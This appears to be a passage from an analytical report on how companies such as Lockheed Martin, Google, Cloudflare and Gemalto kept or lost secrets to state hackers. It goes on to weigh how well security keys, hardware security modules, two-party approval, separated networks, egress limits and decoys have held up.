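Lockheed Martin, Google, Cloudflare and Gemalto have the best-known claims to have kept a state attacker away from what mattered most. The evidence for these claims ranges from a minute-by-minute log to a press release that outside experts did not believe.

### Lockheed Martin

The hackers who stole from RSA in 2011 later targeted Lockheed Martin, the American defense contractor that makes the F-35 fighter jet. According to Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin*, they first broke into one of Lockheed's suppliers, then logged in to Lockheed's network with a valid password and SecurID code.

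Lockheed Martin lost no information in the SecurID attack, its director of cybersecurity, Steve Adegbite, said in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). "We almost missed it," he said. His team first took the intruder for a new person in the department, but the intruder was trying to extract, in stages, data that had nothing to do with the real user's job. Lockheed's software refuses data even to a logged-in user who has no work reason to see it, so the intruder's attempts to open things kept failing. The team watched for a while to learn the intruder's methods and then shut down the attack.

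Lockheed calls its method the kill chain. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, a 2011 paper by Lockheed employees Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The hacker researches the target, builds a malicious file, delivers it, gets it to run by exploiting a flaw, installs a backdoor, opens a channel for sending commands, and finally goes after the secret. A defender who breaks any one stage stops the attack. Hackers reuse their tools, so a defender who studies every stage of a failed attack can recognize the next attack by what hasn't changed.

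The paper's example begins on March 3, 2009, when five employees received an email about an aerospace conference. The attached PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had acknowledged but not yet fixed. Lockheed's analysts caught the email and analyzed the file. The next day they blocked a second email from the same sender with the same backdoor.

The third email, on March 23, had a new sender, a new subject ("Celebrities Without Makeup") and a PowerPoint file that used a zero-day. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and fixed it on May 12. Lockheed still blocked the email because the attackers had used the same internet address as on March 4, scrambled the file by the same method and hidden the same backdoor in it.

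According to Hutchins and colleagues, Lockheed kept its secrets even though the attacker used a zero-day exploit. They didn't identify the attacker, so it may not have been a state.

The method is weaker against an intruder who has a valid login. Suppose a firm has a 30 percent chance of stopping an intruder at each of the five stages from delivery onward. If those chances are independent, it stops 83 percent of attacks. An intruder who can simply log in may not need to deliver a file, exploit a flaw, install a backdoor or open a hidden channel, which would leave the firm only a 30 percent chance of stopping the attack at the last stage. Lockheed was close to that position in 2011, when it relied on limits to what each user could open and on staff who noticed odd behavior.

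There is little independent evidence that Lockheed lost nothing in 2011. A week after the attack, Lockheed Martin (2011) announced that it had detected it "almost immediately" on May 21 and that no customer, program or employee personal data had been compromised. The claim of quick detection is hard to reconcile with Adegbite's account that the company "almost missed it," although he may have been describing a different intrusion, since Dark Reading mentions at least one other attempt around the same time. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the Pentagon called the impact on its own work "minimal," but that the Department of Homeland Security was still determining the extent of the attack. Neither the company nor the government released any specifics.

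The Pentagon was in a good position to know, but it had reasons not to tell the thieves what they had missed. The intrusion was probably contained, but Lockheed's defenses didn't cover data held by its partners. Two years earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that hackers copied several terabytes of data about the F-35, apparently through contractors on the project.

### Google

After Operation Aurora, Google started rebuilding the way its employees reach internal systems, according to BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website about the project. Most firms defend the edge of their network and largely trust whatever is inside it. Ward and Beyer (2014) explained in *BeyondCorp* that Google had begun to assume its own office network was as dangerous as the public internet.

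In their example, an engineer opens Google's code review tool. The request goes to a gateway, where the laptop presents a digital certificate showing that Google manages it. The engineer logs in with a password and a second proof of identity and receives a token that soon expires. The gateway then checks that the person is an engineer, that the laptop is in good standing, and that it trusts both enough for this tool. It repeats these checks on every request. A laptop without recent security updates may lose some access.

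Under this system, a hacker who gets onto the office network gains very little. A stolen password is also much less useful. The hackers who used leaked passwords at NXP, for example, would have needed a company-managed device too. But a hacker who controls an employee's laptop can still use whatever that employee can use.

Five years after Aurora, Google was still moving employees to its new system. It ran software on their computers that tested their traffic against the new rules, and it enforced the rules on a machine only after 30 days in which more than 99.99 percent of that machine's traffic would have passed. The machine then had to work under the rules for another 30 days. Some older programs still couldn't use the new system.

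BeyondCorp did not protect the traffic between Google's data centers. In October 2013 The Washington Post published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to the extract in Statewatch's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say*, the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying entire data flows from the fiber-optic cables connecting the data centers.

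Google had approved a plan to encrypt these links in 2012 and sped it up in June 2013, after earlier reports of NSA surveillance (Benton Institute's *Google encrypts data amid backlash against NSA spying*). In November a Google security engineer, writing in a personal capacity, said all the traffic shown in the leaked slides was now encrypted (iTnews' *Google blocks NSA by encrypting data on fibre links*). Google officially announced the change the following March (WKNO's *Google Says It's Beefed Up Encryption Because Of NSA Revelations*, 2014). So Google did lose customers' data, rather than its own designs, to states after Aurora.

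Google's most quoted success is against phishing. In early 2017 it began requiring all employees to log in with a security key, a small USB device that replaces one-time codes. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since. Google had more than 85,000 employees, so the claim covers roughly 125,000 employee-years.

That is strong evidence that the keys work against ordinary phishing, because so many employees must have received phishing emails. It is weaker evidence about rare, expensive attacks. By the shortcut used earlier for clean records, a year and a half without takeovers is compatible with up to two a year across the company. The claim also counts only takeovers that someone noticed, and phishers may have stolen passwords they couldn't use. Sophos News also raised this last possibility in *Google hasn't suffered an employee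 phishing compromise in over a year* (2018).

In June 2025, criminals took contact details of small and medium businesses from a customer database that Google kept with Salesforce, a software company, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025). Callers in this campaign posed as IT support and persuaded employees to connect a malicious app to their company's database, so the attack didn't depend on a fake login page. Google cut off the access after what it called a small window of time. It didn't explain exactly how its own employee was fooled, but a security key can't help much if a real employee approves the wrong app on the real site.

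No state break-in to Google's corporate network has become public in the 17 years since Aurora. If every break-in became public, that record would put the upper limit on the yearly chance of one at about 16 percent, and if only half did, at about 32 percent. The record probably reflects good defenses, because China's hackers are unlikely to have lost interest in Google after 2009, but no outsider has published a test of those defenses. Google did lose AI secrets to an employee, Linwei Ding, who had legitimate access.

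### Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a global network that carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. In October 2023 hackers broke into Okta, which handles logins for Cloudflare and many other firms, and used a stolen token to get into Cloudflare's Okta account. Cloudflare caught them, and two days later the post *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reported that the company had contained the attack.

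The Okta break-in had exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials, and Cloudflare failed to change four of them because staff wrongly believed they were unused. One was an access token and three were for service accounts, which are accounts for programs instead of people. The intruder used them to get back in in November. The table is based on *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, which Cloudflare published in February 2024. Times are in UTC.

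| November 2023 | What the intruder did | What Cloudflare did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Tried Okta and Cloudflare's dashboard and failed; entered an isolated system with no customer data | Recorded it in logs |
| 15–16 | Entered the internal wiki and bug tracker; created an account that looked like an employee's | Recorded it in logs |
| 17–21 | Mostly stayed away, apart from testing the access | Recorded it in logs |
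| 22–23 | Installed a remote-control tool; tried and failed to reach equipment in a new data center in Brazil; opened 120 code repositories and packed up 76 | Recorded it in logs |
| 23, 15:58 | Added a service account to an administrator group | Got an automatic alert at 16:00 and disabled the account at 16:35 |
| 24 | Last activity at 10:44 | Removed the remote-control tool at 11:59 |

The intruder had access to some of Cloudflare's systems for ten days and was undisturbed for the first nine. Looking for ways into the company's global network, they read 202 of the wiki's 194,100 pages and 36 of about two million bug reports, including one about Cloudflare's response to the Okta break-in. The stolen credentials worked on only a few systems, and access rules, firewalls and security keys kept the intruder out of the rest.

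Cloudflare was also a little lucky. The published timeline shows no alert until the intruder changed an administrator group, a conspicuous step. An intruder who had quietly kept reading might have gone undetected for much longer; the one at F5 did almost nothing for more than a year.

A large part of Cloudflare's technical staff worked on the cleanup until January 5. They replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled the software on every machine in the global network. They sent the Brazilian equipment back to its manufacturers, who found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway.

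Cloudflare has the best evidence of the four firms. It had logs from the first day, and CrowdStrike, a security company it brought in to investigate independently, found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. The evidence that a state was responsible is weaker, because Cloudflare said only that the attacker was likely a nation-state and did not name a country.

Whether Cloudflare succeeded also depends on which secrets mattered. It couldn't tell whether the 76 repositories had left its network, so it assumed they had. It considers its source code less precious than the code of companies that sell software for customers to install, and it was more concerned about passwords and security flaws that the code might reveal. A company whose main secret was its code would have had to count the same intrusion as a loss.

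### Gemalto

Gemalto, a French-Dutch company, was the world's largest maker of SIM cards, the chips that identify a phone to its network. Each card holds a secret key, and the phone company keeps a copy. A spy who has the key can decrypt that phone's calls. Gemalto therefore had to protect the keys both in its factories and when it sent them to phone companies.

The Intercept (2015) published documents from Snowden that described a GCHQ and NSA operation in 2010 and 2011. The agencies read the email of people at SIM makers and phone companies to find files of encryption keys sent between them. In one two-week trial, they got 85,000 keys from six email addresses. GCHQ also claimed to have planted malware on several computers at the SIM maker Gemalto, and one slide read, "We believe we have their entire network."

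Six days later, Gemalto (2015) accepted that the operation had probably happened but denied that it could have led to a massive theft of keys. It had detected two sophisticated intrusions in 2010, one against the office network at a French site and one that used fake emails to a customer. It said that the spies had reached only office networks and that the keys were on separate networks with no outside connection. It also said it had never supplied four of the twelve phone companies listed in the documents, including the Somali company that lost 300,000 keys.

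Experts quoted in The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2015) were unconvinced, for several reasons:

- Gemalto learned of the operation from journalists, and its security team had at first found no trace of it. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union thought the company had merely asked its staff which attacks they had detected, which can't reveal the ones they missed.
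- Ronald Prins, co-founder of Fox-IT, the company that later traced NXP's intruders, said nobody could do a true forensic investigation of such a complex network in six days.
- Gemalto claimed that calls on 3G and 4G networks were safe even if spies had the keys. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, said this was wrong because no encryption survives the theft of its key.

Green's objection is the most damaging, because a company that makes a mistake about its own main product deserves less trust in what it says about its network. Gemalto also had money at stake, since its market value had at one point fallen by half a billion dollars after the story.

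The skeptics had no inside information either, and a proud intelligence officer's slide isn't proof. GCHQ's plans for 2011 still included the goal of getting into the French headquarters and its "core data repositories", which suggests that it didn't yet have everything. It isn't known whether the spies reached the main store of keys.

The same documents contain better evidence for a narrower success. GCHQ's automated search for keys in transit failed against Pakistani networks, a priority target, and its analysts guessed that those networks had started transferring keys more securely. Gemalto confirmed that its transfers to Pakistani phone companies were using its secure system at the time. This evidence is rare because it comes from the attacker's own record of its failure, which was never meant to be public.

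### What do the successes have in common?

| Case | What protected the secret | Evidence beyond the firm's word | Most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin, 2009 | Recognizing reused tools | None | Held |
| Lockheed Martin, 2011 | Limits on what each user could open | A brief Pentagon comment | Contained |
| Google's office network since Aurora | Checks on every device and user | No break-in by a state made public | Unknown, possibly held |
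| Google's data-center links | Nothing, until it encrypted them | Leaked NSA documents | Lost |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | Separate access rules and an automatic alert | CrowdStrike's review | Contained |
| Gemalto, 2010–11 | Separate networks, by its own account | GCHQ documents, which partly conflict with it | Unknown |

The firms that did well had people watching the network who could act within minutes or hours, and they spent heavily. In 2015 Lockheed Martin was handling 1.75 billion readings a day from its security sensors and could store about 200 terabytes of recorded traffic, less than four days' worth if its internet lines ran full (Lockheed Martin 2015). Adegbite called the kill chain a multimillion-dollar investment that made sense only for firms that expect this kind of attacker.

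Having been attacked before also seems to help. Google rebuilt its security after the Aurora attack, and by 2011 Lockheed had been studying targeted emails for years. But Cloudflare, which had already been through one break-in at Okta in 2022, still failed to replace four credentials after the second.

Relying little on outside companies may have helped Google, which writes much of its own software. Its 2025 loss was from a system run by another company. Lockheed and Cloudflare did not have this advantage, but both limited the damage inside their own networks after intruders reached Lockheed through a supplier and Cloudflare through its login provider.

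None of these features cleanly separates the successes from the failures. Microsoft had more money than Lockheed and had been through the SolarWinds intrusion before it lost its signing key. RSA's staff spotted their intruder during the theft and still lost the seeds. The clearest difference between RSA and Lockheed is how far an intruder could get with one stolen login. RSA's hackers were able to work their way from one employee's access to the secret, while Lockheed's systems repeatedly denied the intruder access, which warned the staff and gave them time to act.

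The evidence for almost all of these successes is the firms' own statements, and firms can be honestly wrong. RSA and Microsoft both gave customers early accounts that proved wrong. Cloudflare announced that it had contained the Okta attack, but a month later the intruder used credentials that Cloudflare had missed. Cloudflare found its mistake only because the intruder came back and set off an alarm. Lockheed made its statement one week after its attack, and Gemalto made its statement six days after the news broke. Neither firm has published a log detailed enough for outsiders to check its claims.

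## Which protective measures have held up, and which have failed?

A firm that keeps its secret usually has several defenses running at once, so it is hard to tell which of them protected the secret. Failures are easier to interpret because investigators can often identify the measure the intruder got past. We can therefore learn more from the public evidence about how a measure fails than about how often it succeeds.

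### Hardware security keys

One-time login codes have the same weakness as passwords. An employee can type a code into a fake page, and the thief who runs the page can type it into the real one a few seconds later.

A hardware security key protects against fake login pages without requiring the employee to type a code. When an employee registers the key with a site, the key creates a pair of linked numbers, keeps the private one and gives the site the public one. At each login the site sends a new random number, the browser adds the address of the page the employee is on, and the key signs both. The real site accepts the signature only if it covers the right address and the latest random number, so a thief can't log in with a signature made on a fake page or during an earlier login.

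The best test of security keys came from criminals. In July 2022 one group texted links to fake login pages to employees of Cloudflare and Twilio, a communications company. Some employees at both firms typed in their passwords. The group got into Twilio, but Cloudflare also required a security key at every login, so the stolen passwords didn't work there. Google's claim in 2018 that it had seen no account takeovers among 85,000 employees using security keys also suggests that they work. There is less evidence of how well they work against states, though they were among the measures that limited the probable state hacker at Cloudflare in 2023.

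A security key protects only the login. Afterward a session token keeps the employee logged in, and anyone who copies it is logged in too. In February 2025 North Korean hackers got into the laptop of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which makes software for approving cryptocurrency payments. They took the developer's session tokens for the company's Amazon cloud account, which let them skip the second login check, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that they worked during the developer's normal hours and went unnoticed until the theft. A firm can make tokens expire quickly or tie them to one machine, but a hacker who controls that machine can still use them there.

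The other gap is the help desk. Employees lose their keys, so every firm needs a way to replace them, and an attacker can phone the help desk and pretend to be an employee who has lost one. In 2023 the casino company Caesars told investors that hackers had got in by deceiving an outside firm that ran its IT support. The hackers at NXP changed the phone numbers on employees' accounts, and the intruder at FireEye registered a second phone. All three attackers targeted the process for setting up or resetting a login. A firm can close much of this gap by replacing keys only in person, which is a nuisance for remote staff.

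### Signing keys in hardware modules

An intruder who can't copy a key out of a hardware security module (HSM) may still be able to make the module use it, as happened at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued digital certificates. A certificate lets a browser check that a site presented as google.com really belongs to Google, and browsers trusted any certificate DigiNotar signed.

DigiNotar kept its hardware security module in a secure room, on a part of its network with no direct access from the internet. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, found that an intruder entered through the company's web servers on June 17, 2011, reached the certificate servers on July 1, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. The investigators counted 531 false certificates, including some for the websites of the CIA, MI6 and Mossad.

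The intruder at DigiNotar didn't need to copy a key, because the hardware security module would sign whatever a certificate server sent it as long as the key was active. Staff activated keys with smartcards, but DigiNotar had no records of when, and the investigators never established how the keys came to be active. Some servers were automatically signing routine lists of canceled certificates, which required an active key. All the certificate servers also belonged to one Windows domain, so one weak password was enough to control them, according to *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011).

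DigiNotar's key for issuing retail card-payment certificates seems to have been safe. The company told investigators that the key's smartcard was in a vault throughout the intrusion. The intruder also controlled the server that issued these certificates, but could not have issued any without an active key. This is the best evidence in the case for keeping a key inactive until a person needs it, although it depends on DigiNotar's account of where the smartcard was.

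DigiNotar noticed 128 false certificates in a routine daily check on July 19 and canceled them. By the end of the month it had canceled about 330 and thought it had contained the intrusion, but it had missed a false Google certificate. In August someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran. The interception might have gone on longer if Google's Chrome browser had not warned one Iranian user, who posted about it on a Google forum. The browser makers then stopped trusting everything DigiNotar had signed, and the company went bankrupt, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a note by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

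The investigators traced the intruder to Iran but did not identify who the intruder worked for. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* described the claim that Iran's government was responsible as press speculation. The case is therefore good evidence about HSMs but weaker evidence about state attackers.

Keeping the key inside the HSM should still give a firm one advantage. The hackers who stole Microsoft's signing key could use it from anywhere until Microsoft canceled it, whereas an intruder who can only use a key through the HSM loses access to it once the firm removes them. DigiNotar got little benefit from this because the intruder had tampered with its logs, which it kept on servers the intruder controlled. Nobody could tell the genuine certificates from the fraudulent ones, so all of them had to be replaced.

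The theft from Binance in October 2026 looks similar. The hackers used an internal service that signs payments, according to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026). Donnelly (2026) writes in a personal newsletter, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, that nobody stole Binance's keys and that the company's own systems signed every transaction. A lawyer quoted in CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) also thought the hackers might have taken over the system that releases the money instead of stealing the key. Exchanges keep some wallets online so that customers can withdraw money at any hour, and no person approves each payment. Anyone who can send requests to the signing service is therefore nearly as powerful as someone holding the key.

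A firm can reduce this risk by restricting what the key can sign. For example, it could set a maximum amount per hour or a list of permitted recipients, and enforce these rules inside the HSM, where the intruder cannot change them.

### Two-party approval

Binance's online wallets paid out without human approval. Bybit required approval from at least three people but still lost about $1.5 billion on February 21, 2025. Within a week, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

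Bybit kept most of its Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, in a cold wallet, which stays offline between transfers. Its staff moved money out through the Safe{Wallet} website, where one person proposes a transfer and others sign it. The hackers who had broken into the Safe developer's laptop altered the website's code. The change took effect only when Bybit was about to move money from its cold wallet, so other customers saw nothing odd.

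On the day of the theft, the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. The transaction they actually signed gave control of the cold wallet to the hackers, who emptied it. The cryptography worked as designed, and every signature was genuine.

Each signer also had a small hardware device that held their signing key and could display the transaction separately from the website. According to Andrew Fierman of the analysis company Chainalysis, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device. Even a careful signer might not have noticed anything, though. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, compared what some common wallets would have displayed for the real and the false transactions. They found the underlying data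 unreadable to a person and the two versions easy to confuse. The transaction was of an unusual type, but Bybit had legitimately approved one of that type in January.

An extra signer adds little protection if everyone relies on the same information. Suppose each signer has a 50 percent chance of spotting a false transaction. Three people who check independently will all miss it one time in eight, but if all three trust the same altered website, they will miss it every time. Two-party approval is meant to stop one dishonest or hacked employee, but Bybit's attackers hacked the signers' supplier instead.

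Several changes might have prevented the theft. Rivas and colleagues suggest a device that shows the transaction in plain language, a simpler wallet program that cannot hand over control, or a service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. The Wilson Center suggests a delay on large withdrawals. The rules and the delay look strongest because they don't depend on a person noticing a problem. Bybit had an automatic system for detecting suspicious withdrawals, but Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point said such systems look for unusual transactions, and one approved by the right people can look normal.

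AI companies use two-party approval to protect files. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its procedure in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee who needs access to model weights has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person has to approve the request. The access expires automatically. This makes a single stolen account much less useful. But the approver can't see everything the employee's laptop does afterward. If a hacker controls the laptop, the approver, like Bybit's signers, can approve a request that looks legitimate and unknowingly help the hacker.

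Public cases in which two-party approval stopped a state's agent are hard to find. The insider thefts at American Superconductor and elsewhere show what can happen without it, but they are weaker evidence than a documented refusal would be. Colleagues may turn down spies' requests fairly often without anyone recognizing a spy, because a refused request looks like an ordinary misunderstanding.

### Separated networks

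A separated network has no connection to the internet, so an intruder has to find something that crosses the gap. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant even though the computers that controlled the plant were offline. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel were responsible, but neither government has confirmed it.

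Stuxnet crossed the air gap on USB drives. Symantec, an American security company, traced the early infections to five organizations in Iran, which suggests that the attackers infected companies whose staff were likely to carry files into the plant. The malware spread from machine to machine, partly through four zero-days in Windows, until it reached the equipment it was built to attack. It then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed recordings of normal readings, a deception much like the one at Bybit.

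Natanz was a government site, probably guarded more closely than any company's server room. USB drives get into less secretive places easily. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that even amateur hackers drop USB sticks in a company's parking lot and wait for someone to plug one in, and that such infections have happened at several American nuclear sites.

Getting malware in is much easier than getting a large secret out. Stuxnet was about half a megabyte and had to get in only once. It carried its own instructions, so it could do its damage without sending anything back. A thief who wants a terabyte has to move two million times as much data out.

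Spies have taken smaller amounts across such gaps. In 2016 Kaspersky described a spying program called ProjectSauron that hid stolen files in a concealed area of a USB drive, then sent them out when someone plugged the drive into an online computer. The hidden area held a few hundred megabytes, which is enough for passwords, keys and documents, but a terabyte would take thousands of trips.

An insider can take far more data out of an isolated network than malware can. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network and took them home on a disc. Isolating a network does little to stop an insider with access unless the firm also removes disc drives and USB ports and searches people as they leave.

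Many networks that firms call separate are still connected. DigiNotar had split its network into 24 segments, but many exceptions in its firewall let traffic pass between them. The intruder took two weeks to get from the web servers to the certificate servers, going through machines that could reach both. The certificate servers were in a room shielded against electronic eavesdropping, but staff could reach them over the network they used to manage other machines. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommended physically separating vital systems as much as possible and putting logs behind a one-way gateway, so that an intruder could add to the logs but not read or delete them.

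Separation also slows work, because employees can't simply copy in a new tool or a file from a colleague. Each exception that makes work easier also weakens the separation, so a network that was properly separated when built may not be a few years later.

### Limits on data, software and access

An egress limit restricts how fast data can leave a system, which makes a large theft slow enough to notice. In 2025 Anthropic put such limits on the systems that hold its model weights. Unusual traffic sets off an alarm, and staff can block it. The company called the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other measures. It hoped to lower them over time until a thief could hardly remove the weights without being caught, and saw them as a step toward putting the weights on an offline network. It said that setting the limits had already forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems.

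No public case shows an egress limit stopping a state, or a state defeating one. The closest test is the Binance theft, where no comparable limit slowed the transfers. The first transfers, worth almost $400 million, set off an alert, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left while staff were investigating. A cap on withdrawals per hour would have given staff time to act on the alert, as an egress limit does for data.

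A software allowlist lets a computer run only approved programs, whereas antivirus software blocks programs it recognizes as bad. Anthropic said only that its allowlist and monitoring software together block less sophisticated malware. Serious attackers have got around allowlists at least once. In 2013 Bit9, an American company that sold allowlisting software, disclosed that hackers had broken into its network, used its digital signature to approve their own malware, and run that malware on the computers of at least three customers. Bit9 admitted that it had failed to install its own product on some of its machines. Symantec attributed the attack to Hidden Lynx, a Chinese group of hackers for hire.

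The Bit9 case partly supports allowlists, since the hackers presumably broke into Bit9 because they couldn't easily get malware past its product. But it also shows that customers were relying on Bit9's own security.

Allowlists are hard to apply to programmers, who run new code all day. The Safe developer's laptop was infected after the developer downloaded what looked like a stock-investing project. The Binance hackers got in when an engineer opened a programming exercise for a fake job interview. An allowlist that approves the tools programmers use to run code may let those tools run any code a stranger supplies. AI researchers work in much the same way, so this weakness matters for labs.

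The third limit is on the number of people with access. Under Nevo's assumptions, which probably overstate the risk, cutting access from 50 people to ten reduces the chance that at least one of them is a thief from 64 percent to 18 percent.

When a firm gives fewer people access, hackers, unlike recruiters, can concentrate on those people. Safe said the hacked developer was "one of the very few personnel" with higher access, and the hackers needed only one such person to change the website. So a firm that limits access to a handful of people should also protect them better than everyone else, for instance by giving them a second laptop used only for sensitive work.

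What each person can access matters as much as how many people have access. When an intruder used a legitimate user's account in 2011, Lockheed's systems denied access to data unrelated to that user's job. An insider can get around this kind of rule, as a TSMC engineer did by borrowing a colleague's login, though an outside hacker would have found that harder.

### Detection teams and decoys

Every firm in the record that contained a break-in, such as Lockheed or Cloudflare, could do so only because someone noticed the intruder. A detection team also needs complete logs and the power to cut off access quickly. DigiNotar had a daily check that worked, but its logs were unreliable. Binance had a skilled team, but it could not shut the intruder out fast enough.

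Binance has published a rare count of failed attacks. Greig reports that by early November 2026 the company had caught and stopped 57 North Korean attempts that year to break in or compromise its staff. In June an engineer installed malware disguised as a popular AI coding tool. The security team found it and replaced the laptop, but the hackers had already learned useful details about the engineer's colleagues. In September another engineer opened the fake interview exercise, and this time the laptop's protection software missed it. The hackers removed traces of their entry, took over two more devices by October 20, and reached the wallet tools by October 29.

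If Binance's own count is right, it stopped 57 of 58 attempts, or about 98 percent, and still suffered the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. A team that stops 98 percent of attempts has only a 31 percent chance of stopping 58 in a row. Some of the 57 may have been clumsy phishing messages that most firms would have stopped, in which case Binance's success rate against serious attempts was lower.

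Binance also said that it lost time during the theft working out how to revoke access and authorizations. This looks like the easiest of these failures to fix, because a firm can write the procedure in advance and practice it.

Decoys help with the hardest part of detection, telling an intruder from an employee. A decoy is a file, account or server that nobody has any reason to use. If someone does, the firm knows at once that something is wrong, and it gets far fewer false alarms than from watching ordinary files. Anthropic lists decoy systems among its monitoring measures but does not report any results.

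The clearest public success dates from 1986, when Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, noticed a hacker using its machines to look for military information. As he recounted in *The Cuckoo's Egg*, he created false documents about missile defense. The hacker spent so long reading them that the telephone company had time to trace the call to Hanover, West Germany. A German court convicted the hacker, Markus Hess, of selling information to the Soviet KGB.

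Modern firms use decoys widely but rarely say whom they caught, because decoys stop working once everyone knows about them. An intruder who reads only what a normal employee would read may never touch one. But many spies have to search a network they don't know, and a few attractive false files might have shortened the nine days that an intruder went undetected at Cloudflare.

### How strong is the evidence?

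The table starts with the measures that state attackers are publicly known to have tested, then lists those that only criminals or unidentified hackers have clearly tested, and ends with the one that has no publicly known test. There is more evidence about the measures nearer the top, but it may be evidence that they failed.

| Measure | Best evidence for it | Known defeat | Tested in public by | Strength of evidence |
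|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection teams | Lockheed Martin, 2011; Cloudflare, 2023 | Binance, 2026 | States | Good that they limit damage, poor on how often |
| Limits on who can open what | Lockheed Martin, 2011 | Safe's developer, 2025 | States | Moderate, mostly from firms' own accounts |
| Separated networks | Spying malware that crossed them took out little data | Stuxnet; Manning's disc | States and an insider | Moderate for large secrets, weak for small ones |
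| Two-party approval | No public case of it stopping a spy | Bybit, 2025 | States | One clear defeat |
| Decoys | Berkeley, 1986–87 | None public | A hacker paid by the KGB | Weak, one old case |
| Hardware security keys | Cloudflare and Twilio, 2022 | Stolen session tokens, help desks | Mainly criminals | Strong against phishing, thin against states |
| Keys in HSMs | DigiNotar's card-payment key, 2011 | DigiNotar's other keys | An unidentified intruder in Iran | Moderate that a key is hard to copy, poor that nobody can misuse it |
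| Software allowlists | Hackers attacked the maker to get past them | Bit9, 2013 | Hackers for hire | Weak, one main case |
| Egress limits on data | None public | None public | Nobody | None beyond the arithmetic |

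## Does government help change the outcome?

A firm can buy or build every measure discussed so far, but a government can add some that are not for sale and some that would be illegal for a firm to try on its own.

### What only a state can do

| | What a government can do | What an American firm can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on attackers | Tap foreign communications, run spies, break into the hackers' own network | Study attacks on itself, buy reports from security companies |
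| Vetting | Check a name against classified files, use lie detectors | Check identity, criminal records and references |
| Arrests | Seize people, phones and computers, and ask allies to do the same | Dismiss the employee, sue, call the police |
| Counter-operations | Enter hackers' machines to watch or disrupt them | Act on its own network, or ask a court for control of web addresses the hackers use |

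Government intelligence can be very good. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the Netherlands' intelligence service had spent at least a year inside a Russian hacking group's network, watched the group attack the US State Department, and warned the Americans. Most firms get a less useful call after the theft. The Washington Post reported that federal agents told more than 3,000 American companies in 2013 that they had been hacked.

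A 1988 law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, but it's less clear how much the tests add. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two while he was spying for Moscow. The classified files probably matter more, since a firm has no other way to learn that an applicant once met a foreign intelligence officer.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 bars hacking back by making it a crime to enter someone else's computer without authorization. The law exempts authorized police and intelligence work but makes no exception for a victim who wants its files back. The RSA employees who tried to delete stolen files from the hackers' rented server probably broke the law, unless the server's owner had agreed. Google may have taken a similar risk after Aurora, though no one prosecuted it. The New York Times reported in 2010 that Google's engineers had got into a computer in Taiwan that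 they suspected was a source of the attack and found evidence of other victims there.

Supporters of hacking back argue that the government can't protect every company. A bill introduced in 2017 would have let victims, after telling the FBI, enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, but Congress didn't pass it. The main objection is that hackers usually work through other people's machines, so a company that strikes back may damage a hospital's server or blame the wrong country. That seems to me a good reason to leave hacking back to governments, though it means a firm without government help can only defend itself.

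### GE Aviation

The clearest case of a company and a government stopping a spy together began in March 2017, when David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio, received a LinkedIn message. It invited him to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, with his travel paid. Zheng worked on fan blades made of composite materials, and no other company had managed to copy GE's composite fan.

Zheng accepted because he was planning to visit family in China anyway. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Xu* (6th Cir. 2024), he warned his hosts that he couldn't share GE's proprietary information. But he didn't tell GE about the invitation, and before he left he copied five export-controlled training files to his personal computer. In Nanjing he met a man who introduced himself as Qu Hui, from a provincial science association, and he received $3,500.

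Qu Hui was an alias of Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in China's Ministry of State Security. Since 2013 Xu had been inviting aviation experts to give talks in China and asking local engineers beforehand what they wanted to learn. While the experts were at dinner, his colleagues hacked or copied the computers in the experts' hotel rooms, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Chinese government intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years in prison*).

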